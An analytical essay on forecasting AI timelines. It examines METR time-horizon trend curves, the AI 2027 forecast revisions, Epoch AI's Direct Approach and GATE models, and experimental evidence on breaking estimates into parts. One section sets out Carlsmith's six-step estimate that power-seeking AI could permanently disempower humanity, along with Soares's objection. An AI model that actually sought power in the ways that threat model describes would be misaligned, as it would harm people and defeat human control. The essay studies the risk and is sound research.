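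Kokotajlo also tried steady doublings at the recent pace of about four months, which gave 2030. A reader who thinks that pace will last can therefore get within a year of his model's date without assuming that doublings get shorter. He was not confident that it would last, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, although nobody expects those to grow superexponentially, and he suspected that companies had got a temporary boost by rapidly expanding one kind of training. He preferred the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, and put his own median for an automated coder at 2030, a year later than the model's.

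### The update of April 2026

In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Productivity (2026), a website that covers AI tools, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both medians had already become slightly earlier since December.

This time measurements seem to have influenced the forecast much more. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon tests, and the forecasters adopted it. gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* quotes them as saying that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected. They still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws.

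In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but wrote that he would move to earlier dates if time horizons kept growing at their current pace. They did, and he moved his dates earlier. This is better evidence that the forecast responds to data than any of the changes in 2025, because he committed himself before he saw the result. The test is imperfect because he had also written that private information would probably move him earlier within a few months.

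The new data are mainly about the pace of doubling. A faster pace brings the forecast date forward whether or not each doubling takes less time than the last, so an earlier date doesn't show that the superexponential assumption was right.

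## The choice of curve as a subjective input

Forecasters who accept the same measurements of AI can still extend them with different curves. A Monte Carlo simulation usually varies the numbers in a curve's equation but not the equation itself, so the range of dates it produces is too narrow.

### What a simulation with one curve leaves out

In the AI 2027 forecast, an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes has to grow to Lifland's threshold of 20,000 hours. That takes 73 months if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, but 37 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Suppose uncertainty about the inputs gives each of these waits a standard deviation of ten months. A simulation that uses only one of the curves will report an uncertainty of about ten months. But if a forecaster thinks both curves are equally likely, the variance of the wait is the variance within each curve plus the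 variance between them:

10² + 18² = 424

The two waits are each 18 months from their average of 55 months. The combined standard deviation is the square root of 424, or about 21 months, roughly twice that of either simulation. The choice of curve accounts for about three-quarters of the variance.

The forecaster also has to decide how likely each curve is. Someone who gives steady doublings an 80% chance expects to wait 66 months on average, while someone who gives them a 20% chance expects to wait 44. Their forecasts can differ by 22 months even if they agree on the data and every other input.

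Lifland and Jurkovic divided their probability between steady, accelerating and slowing growth, which is better than assuming a single curve. But they chose the percentages by judgment. They also assigned all the probability of acceleration to one curve, although titotal pointed out that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential.

### Curves that agree about the past

To show how little METR's data restrict the choice, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them. One has the same form as the AI 2027 curve, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", puts a quadratic in the exponent:

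*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · 2^(*Bt* + *At*²)

With *t* in years, the fitted values are *B* = 2.17 and *A* = 0.1. The horizon starts out doubling 2.17 times a year, and this rate rises by 0.2 every year. After five years a doubling takes 3.8 months, down from 5.5 at the start, and the horizon is still finite, whereas the first curve reaches infinity after 4.6 years.

Both curves have three fitted parameters and start at 9.5 minutes, and titotal found the difference in fit negligible. But by 2030, one predicts an infinite time horizon and the other predicts a horizon of a few months.

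titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they reached Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours and Lifland's of 20,000.

| Curve | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
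| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal published the six curves in mid-2025, and the dates they give range from about a year after that to never. titotal endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely. Some fit only if the forecaster discards part of the data. The third, for example, is fitted only to data from 2024 onward, on the grounds that a new training method started a new trend. Choosing which data to include is therefore also a judgment, and it can matter as much as the choice of equation.

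A more formal analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, treats METR's tasks like exam questions of varying difficulty and estimates each AI's ability from its results. It then fits four curves to the growth of ability: steady doubling, two kinds of acceleration, and growth that levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, and the author concluded, "Your priors rule here." However, this test isn't very sensitive to the choice of curve, because the model also estimates each AI's ability from that AI's other results and so can predict one hidden result fairly well with any of the four. Hiding all the results of the newest systems would be a harder test.

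The data exclude some shapes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the systems of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, which adds the same number of minutes every year, or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time. METR also rejects a logistic curve, because growth shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't show that no ceiling exists.

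### Three predictions for May 2026

METR's later measurements allow a small test of these curves. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, or 186 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, 13 months earlier, the predictions were:

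- Doublings every 7 months: 15 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 54 minutes
- Doublings every 4.5 months: 15 × 2^(13/4.5) ≈ 111 minutes
- A first doubling of 4.5 months, and each later one 10% shorter: 15 × (1 − 0.1 × 13/4.5)^(−6.58) ≈ 141 minutes

All three forecasts were too low. The accelerating curve came closest, and METR's long-run trend was too low by a factor of more than three. But the ranking depends heavily on the date of the comparison. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. On 20 April 2026, the longest measured 80% horizon was still an hour and a half.

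| Date | 7-month doublings | 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 33 min | 51 min | 54 min | 27 min |
| April 2026 | 49 min | 95 min | 115 min | 90 min |
| May 2026 | 54 min | 111 min | 141 min | 186 min |

In December every curve was too high. In April the curve that assumed steady doubling every 4.5 months was almost exactly right. Less than three weeks later, one new system made every curve too low.

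Experts relying on unaided judgment also underestimated the pace. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel between 20 April and 11 May, and the median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview had nearly reached that with more than seven months of the year left.

### Why the measurement can't identify the shape

METR changed its tasks between the first measurement and the last. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a move from 170 tasks to 228, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. The effect on the 15-minute starting point is probably smaller, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose by only 7%.

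In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had made 80% horizons look too short, so some of the apparent growth from 15 to 186 minutes may come from the correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of fitting an AI's success rate would raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. The two faster trend curves predict 111 and 141 minutes, a difference of only 27%, so the choice of curve for measuring a single AI can matter more than the choice between those two trend curves.

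The version of Mythos Preview that METR tested wasn't the final one either. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* estimates the launch version's time horizon at 4.6 hours, based on Anthropic's own index of AI capability.

The three predictions also leave out AI's effect on AI research, which the AI 2027 model included in every run. Adding it with Lifland's median inputs changes which curve looks best:

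| Research speedups | 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111 min | 141 min |
| Original equation | 157 min | 383 min |
| Equation after the bug fix | 129 min | 194 min |

The measured 186 minutes is closer to the prediction from steady doublings with the original equation, but nearly matches the prediction from shrinking doublings with the corrected one.

A forecaster can also match the measurement by changing the pace of doubling instead of the shape of the curve. A curve that doubles steadily every 3.6 months passes through 186 minutes in May 2026, and so does one whose first doubling takes 4.1 months and whose later doublings each take 10% less time than the one before. The steady curve reaches Lifland's threshold in early 2030 and the other in early 2028. The AI 2027 forecasters also changed the pace in their April update. They had put the current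 doubling time at 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo shortened it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

As time passes, the two curves begin to differ clearly at about the point where METR's current tasks become too short to measure the horizon reliably. By April 2027, steady 4.5-month doublings give a horizon of 10 hours, while the accelerating curve gives 38. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours.

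The 2026 measurements count against four of titotal's six curves. Two predicted a horizon of 250 hours by the middle of the year, far above anything METR has measured. Quadexp and METR's long-run trend predicted less than an hour for May 2026, which was much too low. The other two curves are still possible. The one that continues the pace of 2024–2025 reaches 250 hours by mid-2027, and the one that levels off at ten hours never does.

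Even the right curve for METR's tasks might give the wrong date for automating real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

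### The fitted law in Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, depends on a different fitted curve. It estimates how much computation a developer would need to train a language model whose scientific writing people can't tell from a scientist's over the length of a paper. The better the model predicts human text, the more of its writing a judge has to read before spotting the difference. DeepMind had measured how prediction error falls as models grow, by training more than 400 of them and fitting a scaling law:

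*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the prediction error, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text, and *E* the error that remains however large the model is. The amount of text an ideal judge needs is inversely proportional to *L* − *E*. To fool that judge for ten times as long, a developer who divides computation optimally between *N* and *D* needs to multiply it by

10^((α + β)/αβ)

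With DeepMind's values of 0.34 and 0.28, this is about 3 million. In 2024 Epoch AI reconstructed the data from DeepMind's graph, refitted the law, and got 0.35 and 0.37, which lower it to about 360,000. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* put the new values into Epoch AI's code. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median training requirement fell from about 10^36 FLOP to 10^34.

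The Direct Approach also needs two guesses. The first is how much more text human judges need than ideal ones, which Epoch AI assumed was between 6.6 and 433 times as much. In the interactive version of the model, which uses different settings from the code, this range gives a median of 2033. Convergence Analysis narrowed the range to between 5 and 100 and got 2039. With a range of 2 to 5, which assumes that people are nearly ideal judges, the median was 2076. The second guess is how much text the AI must write without being detected. Requiring ten papers instead of one moved the median to 2057.

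Although DeepMind measured the scaling law, guesses about judges can move the date by decades. The forecast also assumes that the law keeps its form far beyond the data. The largest training run at the time used about 10^25 FLOP, a billionth of the lower of the two requirements. Refitting the law can correct its exponents but can't show whether its form changes in that gap.

### Substituting AI for labour in GATE

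GATE is Epoch AI's economic model of automation, in which AI raises output and some of the money pays for more chips. Results in economic models of this kind depend on how well abundant AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on others. Economists often describe this with a single number, the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose AI can do a share *x* of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and people move to the remaining tasks. If σ is below 1, total output can rise at most by a factor of

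1/(1 − *x*)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table shows this limit when AI can do half of all tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4-fold |
| 0.67 | 8-fold |
| 0.9 | About 1,000-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The second row is the same as the upper limit in Davidson's takeoff speeds model. A simulation can draw σ from a distribution like any other input, but a small change in σ near 1 can turn a modest boom into unlimited growth. The choice of range for σ can therefore determine whether the model allows unlimited growth. Past data are of limited help in choosing that range, because no economy has ever had unlimited AI labour for half of its tasks.

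Other assumptions may not be adjustable. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE's technical report, Ryan objected that GATE seemed to ignore the effects of AI becoming much faster or better than people at research. When he ran the model online, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He thought he disagreed with the model's structure and couldn't compensate by changing parameters, though he had trouble with the website and wasn't certain. If he was right, varying the inputs would hardly ever produce a scenario as aggressive as his median.

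### What the remedies can settle

Back-tests can reject a curve that fails on recent data, as titotal's two fitted curves now have. With time counted from April 2025, the curve that reaches infinity predicted a horizon of about 80 minutes for May 2026, and quadexp predicted about 53 minutes. The measured horizon was more than twice as long as either prediction, so both curves need new parameters. Their failure doesn't show which shape will be more accurate in 2030.

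Held-out data are more useful for choosing a curve when there are more of them. METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting an AI's success rate by hiding one group of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results. The version that predicted best gave every AI the same slope, whereas METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each. METR could make this comparison because it had several attempts by each AI at about 230 tasks. It has much less data on the trend over time, since the new suite covers only 11 systems that set a record when they came out.

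Statistical penalties for extra parameters discourage forecasters from fitting noise. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common example, a forecaster with 11 data points should add a parameter only if it reduces the squared error by at least a fifth. This is a good argument against fitting the AI 2027 model's nine or more parameters to METR's trend. The penalty doesn't help forecasters choose between titotal's two curves, because both have three parameters. METR and titotal both prefer a plain exponential for so few points. That is a sensible default, but a curve's simplicity is weak evidence that AI progress will follow it for another five years.

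Averaging over several curves gives a range that better reflects the uncertainty, and new data can in principle correct the weight on each curve. Suppose METR's 80% figures are typically off by a factor of 1.5. The May 2026 result is then about 80 times as likely under the accelerating curve as under 7-month doublings, but only 1.8 times as likely as under 4.5-month doublings. A forecaster who started with even odds between acceleration and 4.5-month doublings should move to 64% for acceleration. The result is therefore much better evidence about the pace of growth than about the shape of the curve, and acceleration loses even this small advantage if the forecaster lets the pace of both curves vary. An average also leaves out any curve that nobody has thought of.

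Causal arguments can better support a choice of curve because they use evidence from outside the trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the recent pace to developers spending more of their computation on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning's share of computation can't keep growing as fast once it is sizable. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that growth in computation will probably slow by about 2029, but that AI could speed up its own development once its time horizon reaches a month, and horizons may then grow superexponentially.

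In November 2026 METR published early evidence about these causes from an investigation of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the reason. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

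This supports including research speedups in a model, but it doesn't show that each doubling of the time horizon is inherently easier than the last. Outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the publicly released systems alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration appears to continue only when unreleased systems are included.

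Researchers can test these explanations against each other before any AI reaches a horizon of 20,000 hours. If progress came from a one-time shift towards reinforcement learning, it should slow when spending on reinforcement learning levels off. If it came from AI doing research, it should continue to speed up as AI takes over more of the work, even if spending grows no faster.

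## Experiments on breaking an estimate into parts

A timelines model replaces one hard question with several others. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether breaking a question up this way makes estimates more accurate. They ask participants about quantities with known answers, such as the number of car accidents in a year. Some participants guess the answer directly, while others estimate its parts and combine them by a rule.

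### Ten questions with known answers

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. They randomly assigned participants to guess directly or to work through a supplied breakdown. They expected decomposition to help with very large, uncertain numbers, because few people have an intuitive sense of quantities like 24 million.

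They scored each estimate by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. An estimate that is twice or half the true value has an error ratio of 2. The table gives the typical (geometric mean) ratio for each problem.

| Problem | True answer | Direct guess | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
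| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
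| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |

Decomposition helped on five of the six problems with large answers and hurt on three of the other four. But only three of the five gains (area, accidents and wheat) and one of the three losses (Argentine immigrants) were individually statistically significant.

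The paper overstates the gains because it subtracts one ratio from the other and calls the result "error reduction". For the six large problems, the median of these differences is 19.78, which the paper describes as roughly a 20-fold improvement. Dividing the ratios makes more sense, and gives a 50-fold improvement for car accidents but only 1.7-fold for trousers and 1.3-fold for shoes, with a median of about 3.4. By the same method, the paper's 458% increase in error on the smaller problems becomes about 43%.

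The figure of 1.86 for car accidents also looks wrong. According to the same paper, a quarter of the people who decomposed this problem answered 1.2 million or less, at least 20 times too low, and another quarter answered 63 million or more. With answers that far apart, the typical error must be at least 2.7. It was probably still much smaller than 93, since three-quarters of the direct guesses were no higher than about 1.5 million.

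Decomposition worked best for the area of the US. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 10,000 to 2 million square miles, all too low, while the middle half of the decomposed answers ran from about 2.5 to 5.8 million. Decomposition made estimates of the number of Argentine immigrants worse. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 2,000 to 20,000, which includes the true answer of 2,800, but the middle half of the decomposed answers ran from 4,000 to 550,000. That breakdown required people to estimate the US population, which they typically got wrong by a factor of two, and they were as unsure of each part as of the final answer.

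MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people how likely their answers were to be within 10% of the truth. Those who guessed directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time but were that close only 10.9% of the time. Those who used the breakdown expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Decomposition made people slightly less overconfident and prevented some very large errors, but it didn't make them more likely to get close to the truth.

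### The experiments of 1975 and 1988

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School on up to five problems. One was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The breakdown required the population (for example, 200 million), the size of a family (four), the share of families with a camera (80%), the share of those with a Polaroid (30%), the packs each owner used (five) and the share of packs that were colour (80%). These example values would give 48 million packs. The true answer was 51 million.

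The students who used the breakdowns did worse in only one of 13 comparisons, with an error ratio of 6.0 instead of 5.9. For the amount of tobacco grown in the US, 64% of the direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. However, the size of the benefit varied widely between groups. In one group, decomposition cut the median error on tobacco from 103.2 to 2.1, but in the other two the error fell from 18.0 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. Each figure comes from only about 25 students.

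Breaking an estimate into parts also left large errors when people knew almost nothing about the subject. The students estimated how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent to a radio contest, and the answer was 66.5 million. Decomposition reduced the median error ratio from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another. MacGregor and Armstrong report that a misprint once turned this answer into 66.5 billion, and that other papers repeated it without anyone questioning it.

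MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, gave five groups different amounts of help with 16 questions. One group received a full breakdown with instructions for combining the parts. Another received only the parts. Two groups made their own lists of relevant factors, and only one of these had to put a number on each factor. The last group got no help. In general, people with more structure gave more accurate answers and agreed more with each other.

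MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed those data and found that the full breakdown cut the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 on six questions where the answers were large numbers and people disagreed widely. On five questions with smaller answers and little disagreement, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. These ratios are for each group's average answer. Averaging cancels some individual errors, so a single forecaster should expect an error ratio above 3.0 on questions like the first six.

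In almost all these comparisons, the researchers wrote the breakdowns, whereas AI forecasters have to write their own. Armstrong and colleagues tested this difference with 22 people. Those who invented a breakdown did worse on both problems than those who were given one, although the differences could have been due to chance. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (1989), Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic trained people to build breakdowns for checking a number they had been given. Participants learned to build complete and useful breakdowns, but a wrong fact in a good breakdown could still seriously bias the result.

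### How errors in the parts combine

Most of this pattern follows from how errors multiply. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), multiplying the parts means adding their errors. An error of 0.3 on this scale is a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. If *n* parts each have a typical log error of *s*, and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the typical log error of the product is

*s* · √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

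Suppose someone splits a quantity into four parts and is typically off by a factor of two on each, while a direct guess would be off by a factor of about 6.3 (a log error of 0.8).

| Correlation between the parts' errors | Log error of the product | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| 0.26 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 15.8 |

When the errors in the parts are independent, some parts come out too high and others too low, so combining them gives a more accurate estimate than guessing directly. When the correlation between the errors exceeds about 0.26, the direct guess is more accurate, even though each part is much easier to estimate than the whole.

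The formula also explains why decomposition does little to improve estimates of familiar numbers. People guessed the number of presidents to within a factor of 1.23, a log error of 0.09. To beat that with four independent parts, they would have to estimate each part to within about 11%. Direct guesses of the area of the US had a log error of about 1.5, so an estimate built from four independent parts would be more accurate even if each part were off by a factor of five.

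A bias shared by all the parts grows even faster than random errors. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. Four such parts would make it more than double the true value.

Adding estimates is safer than multiplying them. The benchmarks-and-gaps method in the AI 2027 forecast adds up the months needed to close each gap. With four gaps of ten months each, and each estimate typically off by five months, the 40-month total is typically off by 10 months if the errors are independent, 16 if they have a correlation of 0.5, and 20 if they are perfectly correlated. Even with perfect correlation, the total is typically off by 50%, the same percentage as each gap. However, Lifland and Jurkovic then rescaled the whole sum using their research speedups, so an error in the speedups affects every gap.

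### Ranges and probabilities

Timelines forecasters usually want a probability distribution instead of a single number, and decomposition has a weaker record of improving distributions. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for a range of values, from their 1st to their 99th percentile, for each of several almanac quantities. Some people gave these values directly, some gave them for the parts of a supplied breakdown, and some devised their own breakdown. Neither kind of decomposition significantly improved the accuracy of the middle estimates or made the ranges more reliable.

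Decomposition changed the direction of the errors. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, and the true value was often above their range. People who used either kind of decomposition tended to guess too high, and the true value was often below their range.

MacGregor and Armstrong's data contain a similar reversal. For men's trousers, the correct figure was 124 million. Three-quarters of the direct guesses were at or below 100 million, while three-quarters of the decomposed answers were above about 117 million. For athletic shoes, three-quarters of the decomposed answers were above 56 million, more than twice the correct figure. Averaging the two kinds of estimate should therefore improve accuracy.

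Henrion and colleagues also told participants the US population, which had caused trouble in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole. They still didn't do significantly better, so a forecaster shouldn't break down an estimate just because the parts feel easier.

Breaking a software project into subtasks didn't fix overconfidence either. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long they would need for projects and for the subtasks within them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% tails of the students' ranges, and estimating the subtasks separately didn't make the ranges more realistic. These experiments are closer to forecasting AI timelines than the almanac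 questions are, since the students were making forecasts and had relevant expertise.

When people estimate the probability of an event in parts, the results depend partly on how they combine the parts. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, had 36 people forecast real events, then used the participants' separate probabilities to calculate the chance of compound events, such as *A* and *B* both happening. The calculated probabilities were no better than direct judgments, either at matching how often the events happened or at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

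Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, got a better result with graduate business students and 32 general knowledge questions. To judge whether *A* was true, the students considered a related event *B*. They estimated how likely *B* was, and how likely *A* would be with and without it. The researchers then combined the three probabilities using the formula FRI later used to evaluate cruxes.

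Probabilities calculated from the students' estimates of the parts were more accurate than direct estimates, and more consistent when the students answered the same questions again. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic, which cancels some random errors and produces fewer extreme answers.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, had already derived how the random error of a decomposed probability depends on its parts. The choice of *B* affects this error. Suppose every probability a person gives, direct or conditional, is typically off by 10 percentage points, the errors are independent, and *B* has a 50% chance. If *A* is 70% likely with *B* and 50% likely without it, the combined estimate is typically off by about 7 points. If *A* is 90% likely with *B* and 10% likely without it, the error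 is about 11 points, slightly worse than a direct guess, because an error in the probability of *B* now has a large effect on the estimate.

This creates a problem for forecasters who want both accuracy and clear disagreements. The best cruxes are events that would greatly change a forecast, but in the example those events add the most random error when used to calculate it.

### How the choice of parts changes the answer

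Two people can split the same question into different parts and get different answers even if they know the same things. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. When they removed some branches, people barely noticed, and didn't raise the probability of "all other problems" nearly enough to account for the missing causes. When the researchers split one branch into two, people thought the same causes were more important.

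Expertise reduces the first of these effects. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made more accurate estimates from a shortened fault tree but still didn't fully allow for the missing causes.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains such results with a general account of how people judge probability. People respond to a description of an event rather than the event itself, and a more detailed description usually brings more reasons to mind. They rate death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" as more likely than death from "natural causes", although both phrases cover the same deaths. Listing the ways an event could happen therefore tends to raise its judged probability, and listing the alternatives tends to lower it. The effect can reverse if the list names only unlikely causes.

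Both effects could have influenced the AI 2027 forecast. Its benchmarks-and-gaps method had six named gaps and a last one for anything else, which made up 13% of the total for Lifland, 9% for Jurkovic and 20% for FutureSearch. If these forecasters made the last gap too small, as people did in the fault tree experiments, their dates would have been too early. But if they had merged "large codebases" and "several projects at once" into one gap, they might have given it fewer months than the two gaps had in total, which would have made their dates even earlier. Nobody has tested how much such choices affect forecasts of this kind.

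### Carlsmith's six steps and Soares's objection

The best-known decomposition in the debate about AI risk is in a 2021 report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. He divided the question of whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
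|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
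| This leads to humanity permanently losing nearly all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The product is sensitive to small changes in the same direction. Raising every probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, would give 13%, and lowering every one by ten points would give 1.6%.

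Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought 5% was much too low and objected that there are many routes to catastrophe. Like the concerned participants in FRI's study, he started from the many things that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

Support theory gives some reason to take the objection seriously. All six of Carlsmith's steps must happen for the catastrophe he describes to occur, so his list also spells out six ways to avoid it, which should make it seem less likely. A list of routes to catastrophe, such as Soares had in mind, should make it seem more likely. The theory therefore suggests that both lists can bias a forecast. However, it describes how people judge the probability of a whole event, whereas Carlsmith multiplied separate judgments.

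Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also give too low a figure for other reasons. People may be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. Someone who splits a certain event into ten steps and gives each 90% will conclude that it has only a 35% chance of happening. People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. If the first step is 50% likely, and the second is 50% likely on its own but 90% likely once the first has happened, the correct product is 45%, but multiplying the two standalone estimates gives 25%. The event may also be able to happen in ways that skip one of the steps, which the product doesn't count.

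Carlsmith was not obviously reluctant to assign high probabilities, since he gave one step 95% and another 80%. The two steps he put at 40% matter most. If Soares thinks AI that seeks power is very hard to avoid, he can raise the third step to 90%, which brings the product to about 12%. Raising the fifth step to 90% as well brings it to about 26%. Much of the disagreement therefore fits within Carlsmith's framework, but a route to catastrophe that bypasses his steps would have to be added separately.

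The experiments can't show whether Carlsmith's product of probabilities is more accurate than a direct judgment. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* cites Carlsmith as a user of this method and Yudkowsky as a critic who argues that it reliably gives probabilities that are too low. It notes that most of the successful experiments on forecasting split a time series into components such as trend and season, which is very different from multiplying the probabilities of steps.

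The same essay proposes a direct test in which four forecasters divide 70 questions among themselves and spend 20 minutes on each, choosing at random whether to use a decomposition. They would finish in under six hours, but the sample would probably be too small. Forecasts are often scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.25 and a perfect forecast scores zero. If scores typically vary by 0.2 from question to question, the two methods' average scores would have to differ by about 0.1 to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take roughly 800 forecasts with each method. AI systems could make that many cheaply, although a method that helps them might not help people.

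### Which conditions AI timelines meet

Decomposition is supposed to help with quantities like the computation needed to train a transformative AI. This quantity is uncertain and very large, with a median of about 3 × 10^34 operations for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, and few people could guess it directly. Forecasting the arrival date involves a much smaller number, because most forecasters expect to wait between a few years and several decades. That number has one or two digits, and MacGregor and Armstrong recommended considering decomposition only for answers with about seven or more digits.

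A tenfold error in the requirement also shifts the date by only two and a half years at Cotra's growth rate, so decomposition could greatly improve the estimate of the requirement while hardly improving the estimate of the date. But direct guesses about the date are also prone to error, because people tend to underestimate repeated doubling.

In AI timelines, only some of the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Cotra had good data on spending and prices, but much less on the horizon length and algorithmic progress. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review of the method, recommends using it only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target. A forecaster who follows this advice would estimate the measured trends separately but stop splitting a quantity once its parts become harder to guess than the whole. The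 defender who replaced Cotra's six anchors with a single personal distribution effectively did this.

Independence of errors is the condition that AI timelines meet least well. The equations link some errors. In Cotra's formula, an error in *F*, the operations per subjective second, carries over to the number of parameters. If *F* is off by a factor of two, the training requirement is off by a factor of about 3.5, whereas independent errors of the same sizes would typically combine to a factor of about 2.4. Other errors are linked because one person made all the guesses. A forecaster who overrates today's AI may set the remaining gap too small, the pace of progress too high and the practical delays too short.

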